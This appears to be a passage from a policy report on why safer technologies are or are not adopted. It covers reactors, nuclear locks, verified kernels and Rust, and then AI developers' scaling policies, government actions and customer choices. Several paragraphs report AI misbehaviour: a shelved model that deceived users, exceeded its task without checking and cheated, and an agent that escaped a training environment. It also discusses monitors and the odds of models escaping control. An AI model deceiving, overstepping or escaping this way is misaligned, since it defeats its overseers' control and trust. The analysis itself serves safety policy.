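| Front airbags | Price, fear of accidents, doubtful dealers, carmakers' opposition | A federal rule, then publicity and demand |
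| Table-saw brakes | Royalties, cost, liability for other models, fear of a monopoly | Nothing yet in most of the market, though rival systems now exist |
| Personalised guns | Doubts about reliability, price, a law that made the first sale a threat | Nothing yet for most buyers, though New Jersey has replaced the law |
| Freight couplers and air brakes | Companies paid while workers were hurt, and equipment did not match | A common standard, then a federal deadline |
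| Side airbags | Little resistance | Buyers already trusted front airbags |

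## Safer reactors, locks on nuclear weapons and verified software

Power companies, armed forces and software firms employ engineers who can test a safety device, which drivers and carpenters could rarely do. Designers have also offered them products much closer to provably safe AI than an airbag is. Power companies were offered a reactor that would shut down by the laws of physics, the US military got coded locks to prevent unauthorised nuclear launches, and software firms could build on an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness.

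### A reactor that shuts itself down

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, and the core can melt if nothing carries that heat away. Conventional plants rely on pumps, valves, backup power and alert operators. In the 1980s the Swedish company ASEA-ATOM, later ABB Atom, designed a reactor called PIUS (Process Inherent Ultimate Safety) that would need none of these in an emergency.

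*Unusual Concepts of Nuclear Power Reactors* (Reisch, 2007) outlines how it works. The core stands in an upright pipe inside a large pool of cold water full of boron, which absorbs neutrons and so stops a chain reaction. The pipe is open to the pool at both ends, but almost no pool water gets in during normal operation. Hot water leaves the top of the pipe, gives up heat to make steam, and is pumped back into the bottom as fast as it rises. At each opening, hot water floats on colder, heavier water inside a bundle of tubes called a density lock, so the two barely mix.

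If the pumps stop, the hot water keeps rising and draws borated pool water up through the core. The boron ends the chain reaction, and the flow carries away the remaining heat. None of this requires a valve to open or anyone to notice the fault. The designers aimed to eliminate any possibility of serious core damage (Hannerz, Nilsson and colleagues, 1990, *The PIUS Pressurized Water Reactor*). According to ABB Atom's *PIUS* (1990), the control system's main task was to keep the reactor running, so a control failure would usually reduce the owner's electricity output rather than the reactor's safety.

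The company confirmed the principle in a test loop that used electric heaters instead of nuclear fuel. It also designed a related reactor for heating towns. Pind's *The SECURE Reactor Concepts* described the heating reactor as ready for the market, but nobody bought either reactor.

Politics explains much of this. After a referendum in 1980, Sweden's parliament decided to phase out nuclear power, which closed the company's home market. OTA, a research office that advised the US Congress, reported in 1984 that no electric utility would seriously consider nuclear power at the time, so utilities that ordered no reactors were not refusing safer ones in particular.

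But utilities in France and Japan kept ordering reactors, and they chose conventional ones. According to the National Research Council's *Nuclear Power* (1992), utilities wanted new designs to have less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of core damage per year, a cost advantage of 10% over non-nuclear alternatives after ten years, and no need for a prototype. PIUS would probably have needed one, since *Towards intrinsically safe light-water reactors* acknowledges that the principle requires a substantial redesign of the reactor and its main cooling circuit.

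The first requirement also meant that PIUS offered little extra benefit to a single buyer. Two reactors that only just met it would have about a 0.12% chance of core damage over a 60-year design life, so their owner would gain little from cutting that to zero. A country with 100 such reactors would face a chance of about 6%, so it would have much more reason to want PIUS than any one utility would.

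Utilities were more willing to buy safety that came with savings. Westinghouse's AP-600 design kept a conventional core but cools it in an emergency with water that drains down from tanks, although some valves have to open first. According to estimates collected by the National Research Council, the plant would need 60% fewer valves than a conventional one of the same size and 75% less piping in its nuclear section. Nobody built the AP-600, but utilities in China and the United States have built a larger version.

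### How one kind of reactor got locked in

Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core and slow the neutrons. But in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes the dominance of light-water reactors largely to a head start. The US Navy had developed them for submarines, so engineers already knew a lot about them when utilities began to order power plants. Each new plant added to that experience and made the next buyer more likely to choose the same type. A technology can dominate this way even if another would have been better with equal experience.

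Suppose each doubling of the number of plants cuts the cost of the next one by 10%. The old design started at 100, and after 32 plants its cost has fallen to 59. A better design would start at 80. A utility that needs one plant will buy the old design. But if others bought seven of the new ones, the eighth would be cheaper than the next old one, and the 32nd would cost only 47. Those first seven would together cost about 56 more than seven old plants, which is roughly the price of one old plant. Paying that extra cost would benefit the industry as a whole but no single utility.

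Real reactors often became more expensive as companies built more of them, so falling costs can't be the whole explanation. Familiarity probably mattered too, since banks and regulators prefer a design with a track record. Understanding Society's *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) goes further than Cowan, claiming that light water blocked designs that were both safer and cheaper. The record of rival designs doesn't support this very well. Germany's gas-cooled THTR-300 closed in 1989 after only 423 days of full-load operation, for technical, safety and economic reasons. But a design with only a handful of plants never gets the practice that improved light water, so its early failures don't show how good it could have become.

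China has since built a reactor of this rival kind at Shidao Bay. Its fuel comes in balls six centimetres across, each containing 10,000 to 20,000 coated grains. Helium carries away the heat, and the core produces so little of it for its size that it should cool down without pumps. According to Tsinghua University's *Chinese HTR-PM Demo begins commercial operation*, builders poured the first concrete in December 2012, and the plant entered commercial operation 11 years later.

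In two tests, engineers cut the power to the cooling equipment of a reactor producing 200 megawatts of heat, and it cooled by itself. *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*, an explanation by the German nuclear-safety organisation GRS, nevertheless objects to calling the plant "inherently safe". The design rules out a meltdown, but air or water leaking into the core can still damage it. The shutdown rods dropped into the core as usual during the tests, so the tests demonstrated cooling without pumps but not shutdown without equipment.

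Most of the 45 reactors China started up between 2010 and 2024 were conventional. The researchers who ran the tests wrote, in a paper quoted by IFLScience, that they had begun projects to supply petrochemical plants with steam at up to 500°C. Ordinary light-water reactors can't produce steam that hot, so the safer design may spread first among customers who want it for its heat.

AI developers can change designs far more easily than utilities can. Utilities want a reactor to run for 60 years, but developers replace their leading models within months. Developers are more likely to be locked in to their training methods and equipment. They have years of practice at training large neural networks on chips made for the purpose, and LawZero's predictor or Tegmark's verified programs would have to compete without that practice. Another difference is that a PIUS reactor would have protected its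 neighbours from a meltdown at that site even if every other utility kept its old plants, whereas a provably safe AI can't protect its users from somebody else's unsafe one.

### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. President Kennedy ordered these locks in 1962 for American weapons stationed with NATO allies. Commonplace Facts (2020) reports that the work cost $23 million and was finished in September 1962. But according to Today I Found Out's *For Nearly Two Decades the Nuclear Launch Code at all Minuteman Silos*, half the missiles in Europe still had simple mechanical locks 20 years later. These popular accounts conflict if they describe the same weapons.

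Commanders want a weapon to work whenever the president orders its use, and a lock is one more part that can fail. The Strategic Air Command, which ran America's bombers and land-based missiles, worried less about an unauthorised launch than about a slow one, according to Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a nuclear security expert.

The worry had some basis. Declassified studies described in Blair (2014) found that a few Soviet weapons could kill America's leaders and destroy their means of sending launch orders. If the codes were also lost, the missiles would be useless. Several presidents gave senior and mid-grade officers conditional authority to launch. Soviet leaders refused to share that authority. Instead, they dug deep bunkers and built a system that automated retaliation.

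The president could overrule the generals, and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, closely supervised the installation of locks on the Minuteman missiles in American silos. But SAC wrote the procedures that the crews followed. In 2004 Blair reported that SAC had set the secret code to eight zeros. Tegmark and Omohundro repeat this as fact in their plan for provably safe AI and say it lasted 15 years. They use it as an example of poor security in critical infrastructure.

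The US Air Force denies it. In 2014 it told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile, as Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reported. Blair had first-hand knowledge, since he had served underground as a launch officer in the early 1970s, with control of ten missiles and backup responsibility for 40 more (a career that the National Park Service summarises). Blair (2015) also answered with documents:

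| Document | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Technical manual, 1973 | The code switches normally stand at 00000000, and the launch checklist has no step for entering a code |
| SAC's official history of 1977 | SAC had to remove the enabling code from the launch centres to end their "independent launch capability" |
| Technical manual, 1978 | A new step tells the crew to insert an unlock code |

These documents strongly support the most important part of Blair's story, that until 1977 crews had everything they needed to unlock the missiles. They are less conclusive about the zeros. The 1973 manual gives the normal setting of the switches, and the official history, as Blair quotes it, mentions a code without giving the number. Blair bases his claim that the switches stayed at zero during a launch on the missing checklist step and on the memories of former crew members, including his own.

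Tegmark and Omohundro should have mentioned the denial. It is also uncertain how long the zeros were in use. Today I Found Out dates them to shortly after McNamara left office in 1968, which would make it about nine years. The code was never the only safeguard, since Air Force rules also required two people to be present and alert. But their broader point holds, because a lock gives little protection against people who already know the code.

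SAC changed the system in 1977 mainly to save money. It wanted fewer launch crews, which meant each crew would be on duty more often, so it decided to let one officer nap during a shift. With only one officer awake, SAC needed a real technical barrier to an unauthorised launch. Blair adds that crews had been sleeping on duty all along, against the rules. The codes for today's Minuteman missiles come from the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*.

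A developer might adopt a verified guardrail for a similar reason, because it could then employ fewer people to check its AI's work. Having fewer checkers would offset some of the added safety. A guardrail set to block nothing would be like SAC's lock, and outsiders would find it just as hard to notice. The public first learned about the zeros 27 years after SAC replaced the panels. Missile equipment changes slowly, so inspectors at least have time to find a bad setting, but a developer can change a guardrail's threshold in minutes.

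An unauthorised launch could have harmed people all over the world, as the worst AI accidents could, yet commanders still put speed first. The locks were otherwise easy to accept, because the military could add them without replacing its missiles and they didn't restrict how the president could use the weapons. A safety specification that forbade certain uses of AI would restrict the president too, so governments would probably resist it more.

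### A kernel with a proof

A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the computer's memory and what each program can access. An attacker who takes over the kernel usually controls the whole machine. The seL4 kernel, which researchers in Australia finished verifying in 2009, is deliberately small. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, it had 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof covered 7,500 of them. The proof was 200,000 lines long.

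The whole project took about 25 person-years, including new research and tools. The proof took roughly 20 of these, and the code only about two. The team estimated that it could build and verify a similar kernel in about eight person-years, twice the effort of ordinary engineering without a proof.

Testing and early use had found 16 bugs in the C code before this stage of verification began in earnest, and verification then found another 144. Many were typing errors or misread specifications, but some could crash the kernel or let an attacker in.

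Speed was not a serious obstacle for seL4. In the 1970s, researchers who tried to verify a kernel had to simplify it so much that it ran about ten times slower. A message between programs took 224 processor cycles on seL4, compared with 206 on a similar kernel with hand-tuned code. The first proof did not cover the fast version of this operation, but Klein, Andronick and colleagues later verified it in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*. They also proved that the kernel enforces its access rules, and extended the proof from the C code to the binary code that the processor runs.

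Changing the kernel sometimes required a lot of work on its proof. One new feature took a day to write and less than a week to verify. Another affected under 5% of the code but broke assumptions throughout the proof, and repairing the proof took about a person-year. Most software companies release updates every few weeks, and a company that had to wait a year for an update would lose customers.

Defence contractors and some commercial firms have built systems on seL4. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a project to run it on a drone. These customers have a lot to lose from a break-in and can keep the critical part of their software small.

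Most software has neither advantage. The team later estimated that verified software costs $200 to $400 a line, so verifying a program of five million lines would cost $1 billion to $2 billion, even if large programs were no harder per line than small ones. Buyers can't see most of the bugs that a proof would remove, and software licences usually protect the seller from liability for them. Verifying only the kernel costs far less, but it doesn't prevent errors in the applications that run on it, such as a banking app sending money to the wrong account.

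The cost comparison with conventional methods is also less clear than supporters suggest. Trustworthy Systems estimates that traditional certification at a high security level would cost $8.7 million for a kernel of this size, but the team has also published an estimate ten times higher. Either way, a proof saves money only for customers who would otherwise pay for such certification.

AI developers change their products faster than most software companies do, so the work of repairing proofs matters more to them than the work of writing the first one. AI is rapidly reducing both for ordinary programs, but a language model has no stable, precise specification like the kernel's. An unverified kernel mostly endangers its own users, although attackers can use those users' computers against other people.

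### Safer languages for new code

Programmers have adopted a more limited kind of proof much more widely. In C and C++, a program can write past the end of the memory reserved for it (a buffer overflow) or keep using memory after giving it up (use-after-free). Attackers exploit such mistakes to read secrets or run their own code. According to Android Open Source Project documentation, memory bugs have consistently been the largest source of security flaws in Android, Google's phone operating system, since its first release.

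Memory-safe languages prevent most of these mistakes. Google now writes much of Android's low-level code in Rust, whose compiler rejects a program unless it can establish that the program follows strict rules about which parts of the code may use each piece of memory. Other checks, made while the program runs, stop it before it reaches outside its memory. Programmers can switch off some of the rules in sections they mark as unsafe, which make up about 4% of Android's Rust code.

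Necula's proof-carrying code originally had similar aims. Memory safety is a very narrow specification, since a memory-safe program can still give a wrong answer or leak a password. But the same specification fits every program, so nobody has to write a new one for each product, and the compiler checks it every time a programmer builds the software.

Google began to favour memory-safe languages for new Android code around 2019. Google (2024) reports that memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities at that time to 24% by 2024. The number of these flaws also fell, to a projected 36 in 2024, so the share did not shrink only because other kinds of flaw became more common. According to Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025), the share dropped below 20% for the first time in 2025.

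Google achieved this without rewriting most of its old code. People gradually find and fix the flaws in existing code, so most of the remaining ones are in code that is new or recently changed. If a flaw survives for 2.5 years on average, the figure Google uses in its simulation, the share left after t years is e^(−t/2.5):

| Age of the code | Share of its original flaws remaining |
|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 37% |
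| 5 years | 14% |
| 10 years | 2% |

Rewriting ten-year-old code would therefore remove few flaws, while writing new code in a safe language prevents most of them. Google also invested in tools that let Rust work with existing C++ code. An early adopter of a safe language benefits at once, unlike a railway that fitted automatic couplers before other railways did.

Rust, the safer language, also seems to save work. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by Android developers, many of whom use both Rust and C++. The Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent 25% less time in review. Among medium and large changes, developers undid the Rust ones about a quarter as often as the C++ ones. This was not a randomised trial, and teams may have chosen Rust for jobs that suited it. But if the language accounts for even part of the difference, using the safer language reduced developers'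 work.

Vander Stoep's comparison of flaw rates is less certain. He estimates 0.2 memory-safety flaws per million lines of Rust, compared with about 1,000 for C and C++. The Rust figure comes from a single flaw in five million lines, which Google fixed before release. One flaw is statistically consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.1 per million lines, still some 900 times lower than the C and C++ figure. A bigger problem is that the Rust code is younger, so people have had less time to find its flaws. Google has also kept another safeguard, which would have stopped attackers from exploiting the flaw.

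Other projects have moved more slowly. More than half of critical open-source projects use memory-unsafe languages, according to a 2024 report by the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, cited by Cybersecurity Dive. Many of these projects depend on a few volunteers, who may not have time to learn a new language.

AI developers could follow Google's example by requiring proofs only for new systems and phasing out old ones. Developers replace models so quickly that the change might take a few years instead of decades. But Google's method works partly because old code gets safer as people fix it. Nobody can fix every downloaded copy of an AI model, so a dangerous one could remain in use long after its developer had switched to a safer design.

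## How AI developers, governments and customers have treated safer options

AI developers have had to choose between stronger safeguards and faster releases, and buyers have chosen between suppliers that restrict their models and suppliers that don't. These choices resemble the adoption of provably safe AI more closely than choices about airbags or reactors do. But most of them involved smaller sacrifices than a proof might require, and no developer has yet had to choose between a provably safe model and an unproven one.

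### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets rules for models that could cause severe harm. A model that makes existing routes to such harm easier must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that opens up new routes must also have them during development. OpenAI announced an exception in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the exception the next day.

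The exception is easier to defend for misuse than for loss of control. If a rival sells a model that anyone can use to learn how to make a dangerous virus, a terrorist can use it whatever OpenAI does, so OpenAI's own filter protects fewer people than before. But if the rival's model and an unsafe OpenAI model each had an independent 10% chance of escaping their developer's control, the chance of at least one escape would be 19%, up from 10% with the rival's model alone. OpenAI could hardly judge that its own model made no meaningful difference. LawZero designed Scientist AI to prevent this kind of escape, so under OpenAI's own conditions a rival's recklessness would be a poor reason to reject it.

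Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. In February 2026 Anthropic listed the safeguards it would adopt alone and a more ambitious set for the whole industry, which it would not promise to follow by itself. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by AI policy researchers, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but did not weaken any safeguard already in place. One executive told TIME, as Semafor reported, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

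Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise because of what it expected rivals to do. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains the promises that replaced it. The promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

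| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor at this level can make such an argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay if necessary |
| One competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
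| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | Nothing specific, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

These promises closely match the race models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader can take more precautions the further ahead it is, and Anthropic promises to wait only while it has a significant lead. The promise to match careful competitors is more encouraging, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would have no reason to keep it. By making this promise, Anthropic is in effect claiming to be in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma instead.

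But one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from that promise. If each of four competitors has an independent 80% chance of showing that it has contained the risk, the chance that all four do so is 41%. If proofs raised each competitor's chance to 95%, the chance for all four would be 81%. Anthropic also warns that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Proofs that outsiders can check could help, if competitors were willing to supply them.

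Anthropic's promise to match a competitor's better safeguards is the one most relevant to provably safe AI. Anthropic compares the cost of matching a safeguard with what the competitor pays. If a rival adopted a provably safe design at great expense, and Anthropic could do the same at similar expense, it would have to make a serious effort to follow, even if the design cost far more than its present safeguards. A working demonstration by LawZero might not count, because the promise is about competitors and LawZero isn't one. Persuading one large developer to adopt such a design first could therefore increase adoption more than building another successful prototype.

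All of this is voluntary, and Anthropic can rewrite it. The company issued four more versions of the policy between April and July 2026, mostly with minor changes. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments in February, and that some now consider any lab's safety promises worthless. Calling them worthless goes too far, because the earlier promises did change what companies built.

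### Safeguards that developers paid for

In May 2025 Anthropic began using stronger protections that it calls ASL-3. They include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic (2026) reported that it had managed this alone and "at reasonable costs". It also said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first policy, which supports the idea of a race to the top.

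Anthropic did this without knowing that its models were dangerous. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But those tests could not show that the risk was high, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Other companies also treated unclear results as a reason for caution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

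Anthropic had also made its security standard easier to meet. In the same month that it introduced ASL-3, it revised the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who wanted to steal the model, from the threats it covered. Until then it had explicitly excluded only insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that the dangers at this level did not justify this protection, and it may well have been right. But a company that writes its own specification can always loosen it, and a proof that the company had met the revised standard would not reveal the change.

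Anthropic decided in advance that it could not implement the most demanding protections alone. It cited a RAND report, which found that security able to stop the most capable governments is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose. Its record so far fits Greenblatt's forecast that companies will adopt safety measures that require little of them and decline the ones that would take them out of the race.

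### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI's conduct in September 2026 fits that forecast less well. The company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception. It also went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them.

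By cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI gave up a model that was expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so it still had new products to sell. The cancelled model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by early December and had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests, so customers waited about two months at most for a better-behaved model.

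OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is good evidence against the strongest version of the competition view, which holds that competition prevents developers from holding anything back. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would adopt an expensive provably safe design, because customers don't want an agent that lies to them or ignores the limits of its task, and a scandal so soon after the Hugging Face incident would have been especially damaging. Suppose an observer thinks OpenAI is equally likely to accept or refuse such a design. If a company that would accept it has a 90% chance of shelving a model like this one, and a company that would refuse it has a 60% chance, the decision should raise the observer's estimate of acceptance only from 50% to 60%.

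A developer can still use a model it declines to sell, and the attack on Hugging Face began in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI now monitors its models across most uses, including every internal use that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. It also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

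Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the company had begun writing safety cases before training runs it expected to make a model much more capable. He acknowledged that the safety cases would add to research costs, according to 李 in *Altman再呼吁共建行业安全标准*. These safety cases are the closest a leading developer has come to the formal arguments LawZero wants. Greenblatt's forecast concerned only very strong safety cases, so weaker ones would not contradict it.

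Most of what outsiders know about such measures comes from the companies. Bengio, Clare and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most of these commitments were voluntary. In a foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that such frameworks are still immature, with few quantitative benchmarks and large gaps in the evidence. The count shows that companies are willing to write down what they intend to do, but not how they would act if a safeguard made them lose their lead.

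In November, OpenAI began letting four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for disputes, conversations with employees and publication. If the assessors can publish unwelcome findings, outsiders will be better able to tell whether a safeguard covers the most dangerous work or only the public products.

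### Requests for a rule that binds everyone

Some AI developers now talk much like Schelling's hockey players, who wanted a helmet rule but would not wear helmets unless others did. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI and other AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

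In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and on-site evaluators at the leading developers, and would let the government block risky training. A developer with a much stronger new model might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation for their own benefit.

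OpenAI followed with a proposal at the end of November. Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, want developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future, and that every leading developer should be willing to make the same commitment. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also praises competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. Altman and Brockman seem to want developers to keep competing under common rules.

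One way to test both explanations of these requests, the helmet problem and regulatory capture, is to look at which companies the rules would hurt most. Suppose a mandatory assessment costs $20 million. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion, but 20% for one with sales of $100 million. A large company might welcome such a rule because it would hurt smaller rivals. But Amodei's proposal is for the leading developers, and Anthropic, in its own policy, asks regulators to spare smaller ones unnecessary work. The waiting period would most hurt whoever had the strongest model, since rivals could use the time to catch up. Capture is therefore a poor explanation of that part of the plan, though it could become a better one if lawmakers later extended the expensive requirements to small companies.

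OpenAI's proposal fits the helmet pattern less well because it does not cover enforcement. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to developers that broke it. A developer risks little by supporting a limit without enforcement. OpenAI suggests a common measure, perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. But a developer could look safer on this measure by improving abilities it captures poorly, so an agreement would also need other tests.

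A public request is also weaker evidence than the players' secret votes, because a company may ask for rules it expects never to get. What companies do before any law exists is better evidence. Altman told employees that the leading labs should develop standards even without the government, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were reported in September to be discussing an industry standards body. They would show that they wanted a binding rule if they gave that body the power to delay their own releases, but Sacks and other critics would have more reason to doubt them if it only published advice.

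### What governments accept and what they pay for

Governments have reacted very differently to limits on their own use of AI than to research on making AI safer. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

Two courts then reached different conclusions about parallel designations under different laws, and neither decided whether Anthropic's limits were wise. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in October. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to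 *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026).

The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A provably safe system that the Pentagon could check and run by itself might reduce that risk, but it would not satisfy a government that rejects limits on use. Commanders would probably welcome a specification that stopped the system from acting without an authorised order, since they don't want to lose control of their weapons. But the same government would probably reject a specification that forbade mass surveillance, however good the proof. The dispute therefore supports the view that parties refuse limits written by someone else, but it provides little evidence about whether governments would refuse to keep AI under human control.

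Canada and Germany have supported work on a safer option by offering LawZero up to C$300 million. Goldman reported that LawZero's earlier backers were mostly charities, including the Gates Foundation, Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute. The offer shows that both governments consider a safer design worth developing, but it doesn't oblige them to buy one or to restrict other designs. They may also have economic reasons, since LawZero will spend some of the money in their countries.

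The public money promised to LawZero is small compared with what the leading AI developers earn. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) cites reports that Anthropic was taking in over US$333 million a month by mid-2025, which is more than all the public money promised to LawZero.

Kraus also describes what the same governments did when safety might have slowed their own industries. Canada hosted the G7 summit of June 2025, where leaders issued a statement on AI and prosperity that omitted the word "safety". In late 2023 Germany joined France and Italy in opposing binding European rules for general-purpose models, though France had proposed such rules only 18 months earlier. Between France's proposal and its reversal, investors had put €105 million into Mistral, a French AI company. One of its co-founders, the former digital minister Cédric O, warned that compliance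 costs could "kill Mistral".

France's reversal supports the competition view, because the government became less willing to accept safety rules once it had a company to protect. Kraus gives several reasons for the wider retreat, including the Trump administration's influence, rivalry with China, lobbying and growing evidence that AI is profitable. NATO's 2025 plan for new technology calls for members to adopt a technology within 24 months of identifying a need, and accepts some procurement risks to do so. A design that took three years to prove safe would miss that deadline, even if it were cheaper and worked better.

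### What customers choose

American companies are increasingly using Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Republican chairs of two US House committees described the trend in a November 2026 report, as The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The companies like these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs consider the models a security risk and warn that removing them later would take years.

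This supports the view that price and flexibility often outweigh a warning about safety. But the Chinese models may be safer in some ways. The best of them are some months behind the American ones, and a less capable model may be less able to cause a catastrophe. A company that runs a model on its own machines can also keep its data away from the supplier, and may reasonably think this makes it more secure.

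Airbnb and the Pentagon may both prefer a model that no supplier can change or switch off. That would undermine a design whose safety depends on the supplier running a filter, because a customer with a downloaded model can leave the filter out. Proof-carrying code would suit such customers better, because they could check the proof themselves. They could still delete the proof and change the program, unless their hardware blocked the altered program.

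The evidence that buyers will pay more for safety comes mostly from Anthropic, whose sales also depend a lot on how well Claude writes code. A better test would be to sell the same model with and without a guarantee, at different prices. Ford did something close to this in 1956, when it offered seat belts as an option and most buyers turned them down.

Demand for unguarded agents may also be stronger than demand for honest predictions. Bengio told Goldman that companies had put their resources into agents because "that's where they can make the fast buck", and that the pressure to automate work and cut costs was "irresistible". If he is right, customers will judge a Scientist AI guardrail mainly by how much work the guarded agent can still finish.

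### From partial safeguards to a proof

How developers have treated partial safeguards is a fairly good guide to how much delay they will accept. Anthropic adopted filters whose burden it considered reasonable, and OpenAI held back a release for about two months. If a provably safe design were no more burdensome than that, at least some leading developers would probably use it. If it meant a two-year delay, Anthropic's policy suggests it would wait only if it were far ahead or if every serious competitor waited too. There is almost no evidence about how developers would respond to anything between these two cases.

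This record is a poorer guide to whether a proof would change anyone's mind. A company may reject a filter because the filter is unreliable, and would have more reason to accept something that worked. But a company may like its current safeguards because it can loosen them. Anthropic narrowed its security standard with a short revision, and OpenAI has kept the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases an unsafe system. Compliant hardware would take away that freedom, so a company that willingly uses filters might still oppose it.

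LawZero's planned monitors for other companies' models may be a better test of whether developers will accept safer options. A developer could add one without retraining its model or waiting for a complete safety proof. If the monitor worked and cost little to run, a developer could not easily cite the safety tax as its reason for refusing it.

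## What happens when some parties do not adopt

Some developers will probably not adopt a monitor even if it works well and costs little. If most developers adopt a provably safe design and a few refuse, the danger might fall almost in proportion to the number of adopters, or it might hardly fall at all, depending on how much harm one holdout can do and whether anyone else can stop it.

### The lowest wall and the highest wall

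Economists call protection against a shared danger a public good, because people benefit from it whether or not they contribute. They traditionally measured such protection by adding up everyone's contributions, but Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that contributions can also combine in other ways.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates this with the defence of a city. If everybody piles stones onto the same wall, the city's safety depends on the sum of their efforts. If each person builds a separate stretch, the enemy will climb over the lowest one, so everyone's safety depends on the least careful builder. Hirshleifer calls this the weakest-link rule. If there are several complete walls, only the highest matters, which he calls the best-shot rule.

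When a party's accidents hurt only its own customers, each party that adopts reduces the total harm, even if others refuse. For example, if 17 of 20 equally large hospitals buy the dose-limited pump, about 85% of the overdoses it can prevent will disappear.

Protection against deliberate misuse depends mostly on the least safe system available, because an attacker can choose which system to use. If models from 17 of 20 companies refuse to help a terrorist, he will try the other three. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) warns that even if OpenAI removed every risk from its own systems, other developers could still deploy dangerous ones.

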